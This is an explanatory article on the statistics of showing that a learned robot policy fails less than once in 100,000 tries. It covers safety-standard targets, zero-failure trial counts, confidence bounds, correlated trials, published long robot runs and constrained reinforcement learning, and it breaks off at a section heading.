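# Can a learned robot policy be shown to fail less than once in 100,000 tries? Testing, safety training and formal certificates

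## Stating the claim: what fails, how often, and per what

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes, such as camera images, joint angles and the force on its gripper, into what it does next. For a conventional factory robot, an engineer writes that rule by hand. A learned policy is usually a neural network whose parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, an algorithm has adjusted until the robot performs well. Developers want to put such robots into warehouses, hospitals and homes, where a serious mistake can injure someone, so operators and regulators have to judge the claim that a policy almost never makes one. A common engineering shorthand for "almost never" is five nines, which means 99.999% success, or at most one failure in 100,000, and how strict that standard is depends heavily on what the 100,000 counts.

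### How training produces a policy

In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records each observation and the person's action. The training algorithm then adjusts the network until its actions are close to the recorded ones across the data set. In reinforcement learning, the robot, or more often a simulated copy of it, tries actions without being shown the right one and receives a numerical reward when they go well. The algorithm shifts the network's parameters towards actions that bring more reward over time. Developers often combine the two methods, starting with demonstrations and continuing with trial and error.

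Both methods improve an average. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 examples barely changes that average, so training does little to remove it unless the designer weights it heavily. A National Academies committee points out in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that a network with zero error on its training data is not guaranteed to be accurate on the images it receives after deployment. Thomas Dietterich, a member of that committee, said at a webinar that machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case (Frueh, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

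### What a complete claim contains

A complete claim about a robot that carries medicines along hospital corridors might be, "Inside this building, at up to one metre per second, this version of the policy strikes a person in at most one of 100,000 deliveries. Our tests support this at the 95% confidence level."

Striking a person is the catastrophic failure, an event that the operator has declared unacceptable before testing. If the operator waits until after a test, it is tempting to classify a serious contact as minor. The declaration also sets how severe an event must be to count, and fields differ on that. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration reserves "catastrophic" for conditions that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. It classes serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew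 as "hazardous", one level lower, and accepts a higher probability for it. A robot that killed one bystander would fall into that lower class, so aviation's probability limit for catastrophic events was set for something more severe.

The claim is about failures per delivery, so the delivery is its unit of exposure. The unit could also be an hour, a mile or a single control decision.

The building and the speed limit make up the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the operator intends the system to work. The committee uses a similar phrase, "operational domain", for the conditions that the training data cover. The two can differ widely. For example, an operator can include "corridors at night" in the design domain even if the data contain no night-time recordings.

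The failure rate also depends on the test distribution, the mix of situations from which testers draw their trials. Suppose the robot strikes a person in one of every 1,000 close encounters, and has a close encounter on one delivery in 100. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000 deliveries, or five nines of reliability. If the same robot moves to a ward where every delivery passes close to somebody, the rate rises to one in 1,000, even though the policy's parameters are unchanged.

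The confidence level describes the statistical procedure rather than the robot. If testers repeated the whole test many times with fresh trials and calculated an upper bound on the failure rate each time, a 95% procedure would give a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repeats. The confidence level accounts for bad luck in which trials were drawn, but not for drawing them from the wrong mix of conditions.

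### Converting between units

To turn a rate per unit into a rate per hour, multiply by the number of units in an hour. For a robot that works without a break, five nines comes out like this:

| One failure in 100,000 of these | Units per hour | Expected failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | 1 | 0.00001 | 11.4 years |
| One-minute tasks | 60 | 0.0006 | 69 days |
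| Movements, at 10,000 a day | 417 | 0.0042 | 10 days |
| Control decisions, at 10 a second | 36,000 | 0.36 | 2.8 hours |

Depending on the unit, the same "99.999%" can describe failure rates that differ by a factor of 36,000, so a claim without a unit is empty. The movement row adapts an example from *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), in which a robot that is 99% reliable and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. At 99.999%, the same robot would make a mistake about every ten days. That sounds tolerable for one robot, but 1,000 of them would make 100 mistakes a day, as many as the single robot at 99%.

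Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the general formula. The two NASA researchers consider a program that runs in a loop, takes in K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p. The probability of at least one failure within t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

For the control-decision row of the table, P for one hour is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%. This is less than 36% because some hours contain more than one failure. The formula can also be used to convert a requirement on the system into a requirement on each input. For a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli get p = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

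The formula assumes that every input has the same independent chance of failure, which is routinely untrue for a robot. At ten decisions a second, neighbouring camera frames are nearly identical, so a policy that misreads one will probably misread the next. This does not change the expected number of bad decisions, since averages add up whether or not the events are independent, but it does reduce the number of separate incidents. If bad decisions come in runs of 20, then 0.36 bad decisions an hour amounts to one incident about every 56 hours, and in some of those the robot may recover before it touches anything. A task or an hour is therefore a better unit for a safety claim than a single decision, because at the end of it an observer can tell whether the robot has struck anyone.

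### Numerical targets in existing standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. A guide by its publisher, IEC (2004), gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the blade must stop within a second, and this function must meet SIL 2. Engineers rate functions that act only on a rare demand, such as a valve that closes when pressure climbs too high, by their average probability of failure per demand. They rate functions in frequent or continuous use by the number of dangerous failures per hour.

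*Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives safety integrity levels (SILs) on two scales, failures per demand and failures per hour. One failure in 100,000 demands is the strictest limit of SIL 4, the highest level, while one failure in 100,000 hours is the loosest limit of SIL 1, the lowest. A figure of "five nines" (99.999%) is therefore ambiguous without a unit. A policy that controls a robot continuously belongs on the hourly scale.

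Machine builders also use ISO 13849, which defines performance levels from a to e. IFA (2017), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists level d as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same band as SIL 2. Level d is the default for a protective stop in the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, so robot makers often encounter it.

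In aviation, the FAA requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", so rare that nobody expects one in the whole service life of all airplanes of a type. The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* gives the numerical version as an average below one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators arrived at this number by aiming for less than one accident per 10 million hours from all aircraft systems together, and assuming about 100 different failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. One in a billion is therefore the limit for a single failure condition, a hundredth of the limit for all the systems on the aircraft.

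| Target | Limit | Same limit per one-minute task | Treatment of design errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4, per demand | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | depends on the demand rate | Prescribed techniques; optional use of the numbers |
| SIL 4, per hour | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | As above |
| SIL 1, per hour | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | As above |
| Performance level d, per hour | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | Qualitative measures |
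| Aviation, catastrophic, per flight hour | below 10⁻⁹ | below 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Development assurance |
| Five nines per one-minute task | 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 10⁻⁵ | – |

Five nines per one-minute task allows 600 times as many failures per hour as the upper limit of performance level d. The figures are not quite comparable, because level d limits how often a protective function fails, which hurts someone only if the function was needed at that moment, whereas the five-nines claim limits how often the policy itself takes the harmful action.

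### Worn parts and wrong designs

The right-hand column of the table matters more for learned policies than the numbers do. Lundteigen and Rausand present the SIL figures as measures of random hardware failure, such as a stuck relay or a drifting sensor. Engineers calculate such figures from component data. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example for a system that shuts valves against overpressure, using component failure rates, repair times, test intervals and the chance that one cause disables several redundant parts at once. The result is 1.29 × 10⁻³ failures per demand, or 3.39 × 10⁻³ after allowing for imperfect inspection and adjusting the common-cause factor. The formulas have no term for design errors.

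Standards mostly address design errors by means other than failure rates. Under IEC 61508, software developers choose from checklists of techniques, including formal specification, modular design and several kinds of testing. IFA lists safety-related software and systematic failures under "non-quantifiable, qualitative aspects". The FAA does not count a design error as a failure, though it accepts that an error can cause one. It relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

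One exception is an informative annex to IEC 61508, which applies the SIL figures to existing software based on failure-free use, for instance 300,000 demands for SIL 4 at 95% confidence. Daniels and Tudor think this is a mistake. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Researchers who disagree with them, including Butler and Finelli, accept that a program is either correct or not, but argue that it receives inputs at random, so its failures also occur at random.

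The statistical side has the better case for learned policies, partly because the alternative is hard to apply. A policy does not wear out, so its failures are design errors, which the hardware tables do not cover. The usual defence against design errors starts from a written specification, but a learned component hardly has one. As the National Academies committee notes, its specification is a set of training examples. The remaining option is to state the probability that the policy meets a situation it handles badly. The leap-year bug shows how a test distribution can miss such a situation, since four years of running had never included the day that triggered the bug.

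### The gap that the National Academies committee described

George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, summed up the problem in two numbers. People in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, he told the webinar that Frueh covered, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". The committee's summary sets 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, against a common baseline error rate of 10⁻⁹, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the difference. Its first chapter makes the same comparison with 95%, and attributes the strict figure to the software part of IEC 61508. (It also prints one nine too many, which turns one in a billion into one in ten billion.)

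Neither passage gives a unit for the 10⁻⁹. ImageNet accuracy is measured per image. If the target is also per image, the gap is a factor of 30 million. If it is per hour, as in aviation and at the strictest end of SIL 4, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would need an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per picture, and the gap is a factor of about a trillion. Both figures overstate the practical problem, because a mislabelled picture need not cause an accident. The committee stresses this point and wants engineers to build systems that stay safe even when the learned part errs, with extra sensors, fault detection, and components that report their uncertainty.

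The evidence is also dated. The report describes the situation at the end of 2024, the 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper, and neither number measures a robot at work. The committee's explanation should stay relevant for longer, since it is that learned components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. But a conclusion about one failure in a billion hours doesn't settle whether a policy can achieve one in 100,000 tries. If each try takes a minute, the second target allows 600,000 times as many failures per hour.

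### Counting outcomes and proving properties

Two kinds of evidence can support a claim about rare failure. Testers can run the policy many times, without examining its inner workings, and record how often the declared failure happens. This gives a failure rate, with a confidence level, for the test distribution they used. Engineers can also write a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings and prove a property of it, for example that no state the model allows leads to a collision. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody would have thought to test, but it gives no failure rate and does not cover cases outside those assumptions. If the proof that a robot always stops in time assumes brakes that deliver three metres per second squared, it does not apply on a wet floor where they deliver two.

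A policy can be reliable without any such evidence. If its true failure rate is one in ten million deliveries, it has that rate on the day it leaves training, when nobody can know it. Completing 500 deliveries without a failure would hardly help, since a policy that fails once in 1,000 would do the same about 60% of the time. Lundteigen and Rausand make a similar distinction for hardware, between the SIL that a risk analysis requires, the SIL that engineers claim from design and analysis before installation, and the SIL that operating records later support.

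Butler and Finelli quote the software-reliability researcher Littlewood, who wrote that even if a program had reached ultra-high reliability, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". They define "ultrareliability" as fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and call reliability moderate when the rate is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³. A robot that fails once in 100,000 one-minute tasks has a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is in the moderate range.

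## Counting the trials a claim needs

The most direct evidence for a claim about rare failure is a zero-failure test. Testers fix the number of trials in advance, run all of them, and accept the policy only if none ends in the declared failure. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes 299,572 trials. At one minute per trial, that is about 208 days of continuous running for one robot, or about three weeks for ten.

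### The zero-failure formula

Suppose the policy fails with probability p on every trial, and one trial has no influence on another. The policy gets through a single trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers want n to be large enough that a policy at the limit of the claim would rarely get through. If α is the largest chance of that they will tolerate, they need

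(1 − p)^n ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

A policy with a failure rate above p is even less likely to pass, so the same n covers every policy that violates the claim. The confidence level is 1 − α, so α is 0.05 at 95% confidence. For p = 0.00001, the formula gives 299,572 trials at 95% confidence and 460,515 at 99%.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p, the "rule of three". Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The same arithmetic gives the 300,000 failure-free demands that the annex to IEC 61508 specifies for SIL 4. Daniels and Tudor give the annex's figure for 99% confidence as 460,000.

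These are one-sided bounds, because a safety claim only needs a ceiling on the failure rate. Some authors quote two-sided intervals, which split α between a ceiling and a floor. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a one-sided ceiling of 13.9% on the failure rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, and a two-sided interval that reaches 16.8%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 369,000 trials without a failure under the two-sided convention, so anyone making such a claim should state which convention they used.

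### The risk to a good policy

A zero-failure test often rejects policies that meet the claim. A policy that fails once in a million trials, a tenth of the claimed rate, has only a 74% chance of completing 299,572 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 200,000 trials, half the claimed rate, passes about 22% of the time. A developer who wants a 90% chance of passing needs a policy that fails less than once in 2.8 million trials.

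Testers can reduce this risk if they allow a failure or two and run for longer. The usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k failures in n trials, it is the failure rate p_U at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n − i) = α.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. When k = 0, only one term remains and the bound reduces to the zero-failure formula, 1 − α^(1/n). For other values of k, a spreadsheet can compute p_U as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The familiar "plus or minus" margin, based on the bell curve, is useless here because it is zero when the data contain no failures.

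| Failures allowed | Trials for five nines at 95% | Days on one robot, at a minute each | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299,572 | 208 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 474,000 | 329 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 630,000 | 437 | 97% | 39% |

The extra trials mostly help policies that are far better than the claim. The policy that fails once in 200,000 trials is still more likely to fail the longest of these tests than to pass it. In practice, if a robot runs into a crash-test dummy at trial 150,000, the developer will probably want to fix the fault even if the statistics may allow the test to continue, and the fixed policy would be different from the one being tested.

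### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Butler and Finelli, the NASA researchers, did this arithmetic in 1993 for software with a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate. If testers run n copies, replace each copy that fails and stop at the r-th failure, the expected length of the test is

D = μ · r / n,

where μ is the mean time to failure, in this case about ten billion hours. Waiting for just one failure takes 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,155 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000.

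A test that ends at the first failure is also poor at telling good systems from bad ones. Butler and Finelli distinguish the producer's risk, that a good system is rejected, from the consumer's risk, that a bad one is accepted. With the producer's risk set at 5%, this test accepts a system ten times worse than required about half the time. Reducing the consumer's risk to 1% means waiting for the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies under test.

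For five nines per one-minute task, μ is 100,000 minutes, or 69 days, and the first failure among ten robots would be expected within a week. Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore does not apply to that claim, though it would if a developer wanted the same robot to meet aviation's 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A zero-failure test at that level needs three billion hours, which would take 1,000 robots 342 years.

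Having three policies vote would reduce the testing needed if testers could assume that the policies fail independently. If each fails with probability p, two or more would then fail together with a probability of about 3p². Three policies that each fail once in 1,000 trials would produce a wrong majority about three times in a million, and testers can support a rate of one in 1,000 with only 2,995 failure-free trials per policy. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Policies that learned from the same demonstrations probably share even more weaknesses. To show that joint failures are rarer than one in 100,000, testers would have to run the voting system itself, which would again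 take 299,572 trials.

### Correlated trials

The formula also assumes that each trial is an independent sample, but trials run on the same afternoon share a robot, a camera calibration, a floor and an operator. If something about that afternoon makes a failure unlikely, 500 trials without a failure provide little more evidence of a low failure rate than 50 would.

The standard correction replaces n with an effective sample size. If trials come in batches of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same batch, then

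n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With batches of 1,000 and a correlation ρ of only 0.01, the 299,572 trials count as about 27,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from one failure in 100,000 to about one in 9,100. Testers would need nearly 3.3 million trials to restore the original bound. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only approximate for a test without failures. A bigger problem is that testers can't estimate ρ from such a test, because every outcome is the same. They have to justify a value with other evidence, such as how strongly minor errors cluster.

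The cautious alternative is to count each batch as one trial. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, jobs are dependent by design because nobody resets the scene between them, so each starts in the state the last one left. The paper recommends using the whole run as the statistical unit, or an analysis that allows for the dependence. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) treats each attempt as an independent trial, and an operator resets and randomises the scene before every real-world attempt. This removes the leftover state, but the attempts still share a robot and a room.

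Daniels and Tudor object that the chance of failure may not stay constant from one run to the next. Their example is a program with a 16-bit counter that wraps around to zero, so it works 65,535 times and then is certain to fail. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each can substitute for running one copy for a million hours. The same doubt applies to splitting a robot test across ten machines. If the failure depends on something that builds up slowly, such as dust on a lens or wear in a joint, ten robots running for three weeks may never build up as much of it as one robot would in 208 days.

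Slow changes in the surroundings can also make results misleading. In Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a report by a robot manufacturer, the reward in one training run rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The engineers had kept a frozen copy of the original policy running in about 10% of episodes, and its reward rose just as much, which showed that the task had become easier and the robot had learned nothing. Conditions could drift in the same way during a failure test that lasts months, and a frozen reference policy would help to detect it.

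### Deciding when to stop

A policy whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test, as intended. Suppose the testers see a failure and extend the test to 474,000 trials with one failure allowed, then, after a second failure, to 630,000 with two allowed. Each of these tests is valid if the testers choose it beforehand. But using them one after another raises the policy's chance of passing to 7.6% by the second stage and 9.4% by the third, so the testers can no longer claim 95% confidence.

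Restarting the count after each failure, with the policy unchanged, is worse, because a run of 299,572 trials without a failure will eventually occur. For this policy that takes 1.9 million trials on average, and a report that mentions only the final run looks the same as a report of an honest pass.

Extending a run that has had no failures is harmless, however. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. That bound is too low only if the policy has survived more than 3/p trials, where p is its true failure rate. This happens 5% of the time, no matter how the testers chose when to look. They do have to report the first failure when it happens. For example, the US company Figure AI livestreamed its humanoid robots sorting packages in May 2026. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the original goal was eight hours and the company kept going "after zero failures",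 according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. The statistics are still valid after that decision, but the definition of "failure" is a bigger problem.

Testers who want to look at results as they come in can use a sequential test, which sets its stopping rules beforehand and accounts for repeated looks at the data. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for robots that also accepts graded scores instead of only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, cites a comparison of two policies that took 80 trials with success-or-failure scoring and 18 with graded scores. These methods save the most trials when two policies clearly differ, but in a test for catastrophic failure nearly every trial has the same result. Even if no trial fails, a sequential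 test still needs at least about 300,000 trials to support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 tries.

### Fixing and retraining

A test result applies to one version of the policy. Daniels and Tudor say that any software change restarts the experiment, unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data, and that the result holds only for the hardware used in the test. Hardware matters for neural networks too. Humanoid's engineers found that the same parameters produce slightly different outputs on the robot's onboard computer and on the training servers, because the machines round numbers differently.

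Software engineers have long hoped to avoid the restart with reliability growth models. These models estimate the reliability of the latest version by extrapolating from the times between successive failures, each followed by a repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure probabilities predicts that the program would reach the required 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the data, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

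The same line predicts a failure probability below one in 100,000 after eight repairs, and the eighth bug would appear after about 65,000 inputs on average. That wait is much more manageable, but the prediction still depends on the line continuing and every repair working.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such curves flatten. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first, leaving faults that each appear rarely. In the paper's data from a command-and-control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

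A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. Confidence is even harder to gain for a learned policy, because further training may change every parameter in the network, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug can often show that most of the code is untouched. Training that corrects one kind of grasp may also change how the robot behaves near people, and nobody can rule this out by reading the parameters.

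Humanoid's engineers spent about four days of robot time training a policy to lift plastic crates, after which it handled 279 crates an hour. At that speed, a zero-failure test for five nines would take 45 days. The company also wants its robots to keep learning after delivery, using each supervisor intervention as a training signal. A fleet that updates its policy every week would never finish testing any version. The developer can freeze the policy during the test, accept a weaker claim for each version, or justify counting old trials towards the new policy.

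### What a clean record can support

Littlewood and Strigini put the limits of a clean record in a form that needs no confidence levels. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, and the program has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, the probability is one half, so after a thousand hours without failure, there is an even chance that the next thousand will also be failure-free. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require observing a billion first. By the same formula, applied to trials, a policy that has just passed the 299,572-trial test has a 75% chance of completing the next 100,000 without failure.

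They prefer this Bayesian calculation because it gives the probability of the event people care about, and they note that the classical approach usually gives a result within a factor of ten of it. The same test gives better odds only when there is a strong prior belief that the system has no faults, and that belief needs its own evidence.

The developer's track record is one candidate. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A laboratory whose last eight policies all met the target would have a 90% chance of meeting it with the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini consider even that generous, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters, and because few methods have a documented record. In robotics, the record would also have to show that each of the eight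 earlier policies had a failure rate below one in 100,000.

Later writers turned these arguments into a rule that testing cannot support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Five nines means a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the lower of those figures. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set such a limit and write that "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd." What a test can support depends on the system, the evidence testers can collect about it and the money available. The limit applies to the claimed failure probability and the confidence in it together.

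On that view, a developer could show 99.999% reliability on a one-minute task by running ten robots for three weeks without changing the policy, provided the trials are close to independent and resemble the robot's real work. If each task takes an hour, the same ten robots would need more than three years.

The retrospective adds that faster computers had made very long tests on emulators feasible, which shifts the doubt to other parts of the test, such as the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether a trial failed. For a robot, the oracle might be a force sensor or a video classifier. If the detector misses a fifth of the collisions, testers need about 374,000 trials without an alarm instead of 299,572. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean trials would also leave people with about 15,000 recordings to check.

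### Trial counts in robotics research

Most published robot evaluations are thousands of times too small to show that a policy fails less than once in 100,000 tries. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers 113 papers, of which 89 report an experiment on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 don't state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that give a count for each task or condition, the median is 15 trials and the most common count is 10. The robotics group at the Toyota Research Institute set itself a standard of 50 real trials per task, policy and condition, and warned that many papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

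| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% |

*RESETTLE* (2026), a method that helps a policy recover from mistakes, is typical of current work. The researchers ran 20 trials per task, and both policies that used the method succeeded in all 20 trials of a button-pressing task. A policy that fails one time in ten would also succeed in all 20 about 12% of the time. A perfect score in 20 trials is therefore no evidence about rare failures, though the experiment's purpose was to compare policies with and without the method.

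Automation makes larger tests possible. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a station where a robot arm opens and closes drawers while software resets the scene and scores the result. One station completes about 850 episodes a day and needed three human interventions in 24 hours. At that rate, a five-nines test would take 352 days on one station, or about five weeks on ten.

Companies mostly set less demanding targets. Humanoid aims for 99.9% success, which 2,995 trials without a failure would support. At its reported speed for handling crates, those trials would take about 11 hours. The company reports 98% success at handing over bottles and 98.9% at lifting crates, but it gives no trial counts, so readers cannot calculate a bound for either figure.

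### The longest public runs

The best-documented long runs of 2025 and 2026 fall well short of 299,572 trials. The system in *RL-100* (2025), which learns manipulation by reinforcement learning on real robots, succeeded in all 1,000 of its trials over eight tasks, including folding towels and pouring liquids. For that mix of tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. If the trials were split evenly, each task had 125 and its own bound is 2.4%. *RL-100* concludes that the system meets "deployment-level requirements", which is fair for a deployment that can tolerate three failures in 1,000 trials. The system also ran for more than seven hours in a shopping mall without failing. A system that fails once every 2.3 hours on average would run that long without a failure 5% of the time.

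A production line gave a larger sample. In June 2026, several G2 robots from the Chinese company AgiBot worked on the inspection stage of a consumer-electronics line for six days, again on a livestream. In more than 64 hours of operation, they processed 17,625 units with a success rate of 99.99%, according to *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. If the percentage refers to units, it means one or two failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in 3,700 units for one failure or one in 2,800 for two, about 30 times the five-nines limit.

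Figure's package run was the largest. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* describes four robots taking turns at a conveyor, where they had to place each package label down. Adcock's "zero failures" seems to mean that the operation never stopped, because the robots did mishandle individual packages. Infobae's *Robots humanoides trabajaron 24 horas, lo transmitieron en vivo* (2026) notes that some fell to the floor and the robot did not recover them. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the roboticist Ayanna Howard saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the belt, which makes at least three errors. Three errors in 80,000 packages would give a bound of one in 10,300, and the true number of errors was probably higher.

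| Run | Unit counted | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL-100*, eight tasks | 1,000 trials | 0 | 1 in 334 |
| *RL-100*, shopping mall | 7 hours | 0 | 1 per 2.3 hours |
| AgiBot, inspection line | 17,625 units | 1 or 2 | 1 in 3,700 or 1 in 2,800 |
| Figure, stoppages | 64 hours | 0 | 1 per 21 hours |
| Figure, misplaced packages | 80,000 packages | at least 3 | 1 in 10,300 at best |

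All of these bounds assume that the trials are independent, which is optimistic. Figure's conveyor repeatedly returned the same parcels to the robots, so the 80,000 placements involved far fewer than 80,000 different packages. Robots of the same model can also perform differently. When six of AgiBot's G2 robots worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November 2026, two "weren't good enough to keep their jobs", according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). A success rate pooled over all six would not have shown this difference between the robots.

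The failures in the table are also mostly dropped or misplaced objects, which few operators would call catastrophic. If nobody was hurt in Figure's run, the upper bound on the injury rate is one in 26,700 packages. But the robots spent nearly all of the run with no one in reach. techAU describes an employee putting a name tag on a working robot's chest. Even if all four robots received their tags this way without hitting anyone, those four encounters would only give an upper bound of 53% on the chance of striking a person in each encounter.

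## Judging what safety rewards and constrained reinforcement learning contribute

A policy will pass a zero-failure test only if it already fails rarely, so developers need to make failures rare before testing. In reinforcement learning, they usually build safety into the training objective, either as a penalty in the reward or as a limit on expected harm. On one simulated navigation task, such a limit cut safety violations from about 12% of episodes to 2%, which is still 2,000 times the target of one failure in 100,000 tries.

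### A penalty in the reward

Suppose the hospital robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and loses P whenever it strikes a person. After each batch of episodes, or complete attempts, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the policy usually earns from the same situation. It makes actions that did better than usual more likely and the others less likely. A collision lowers the score of the actions that led to it, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat them.

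The size of the collision penalty P determines how much extra delivery reward outweighs one more collision. If hurrying round a blind corner adds 0.01 to the average reward per delivery and causes one extra collision in 100,000 deliveries, the extra collisions subtract P/100,000 from that average. Slowing down therefore earns more reward only if P is above 1,000. With a penalty of 100, which looks severe next to a reward of 1, the policy with the highest average reward still hurries. The designer rarely knows these numbers in advance, and a penalty that is far too large can teach the robot to stand still.

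### A budget for expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer set a limit on harm instead of an exchange rate. At each time step t, the robot is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t, and receives a reward r and a separate safety cost c, a number that the designer assigns to unsafe events. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

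maximise J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, E is the average over the episodes it would produce, and d is the safety budget. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, gives less weight to events further in the future.

This framework can express a five-nines requirement exactly. Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, nothing else has a cost, and γ is 1. The expected cost then equals the probability of a catastrophe per episode, and the designer can set d to 0.00001. Discounting breaks this equality because later catastrophes count for less. With γ at 0.99, a collision 500 steps into an episode counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start.

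When there are finitely many states and actions and their effects are known, linear programming can find the best policy. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this policy may have to choose at random. For example, if the only options are a fast policy with an expected cost of 0.3 and a careful one with 0.1, the best choice under a limit of 0.2 is to use each half the time. When speed and safety conflict, the optimal policy's expected cost is as high as the limit allows.

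### How algorithms enforce the budget

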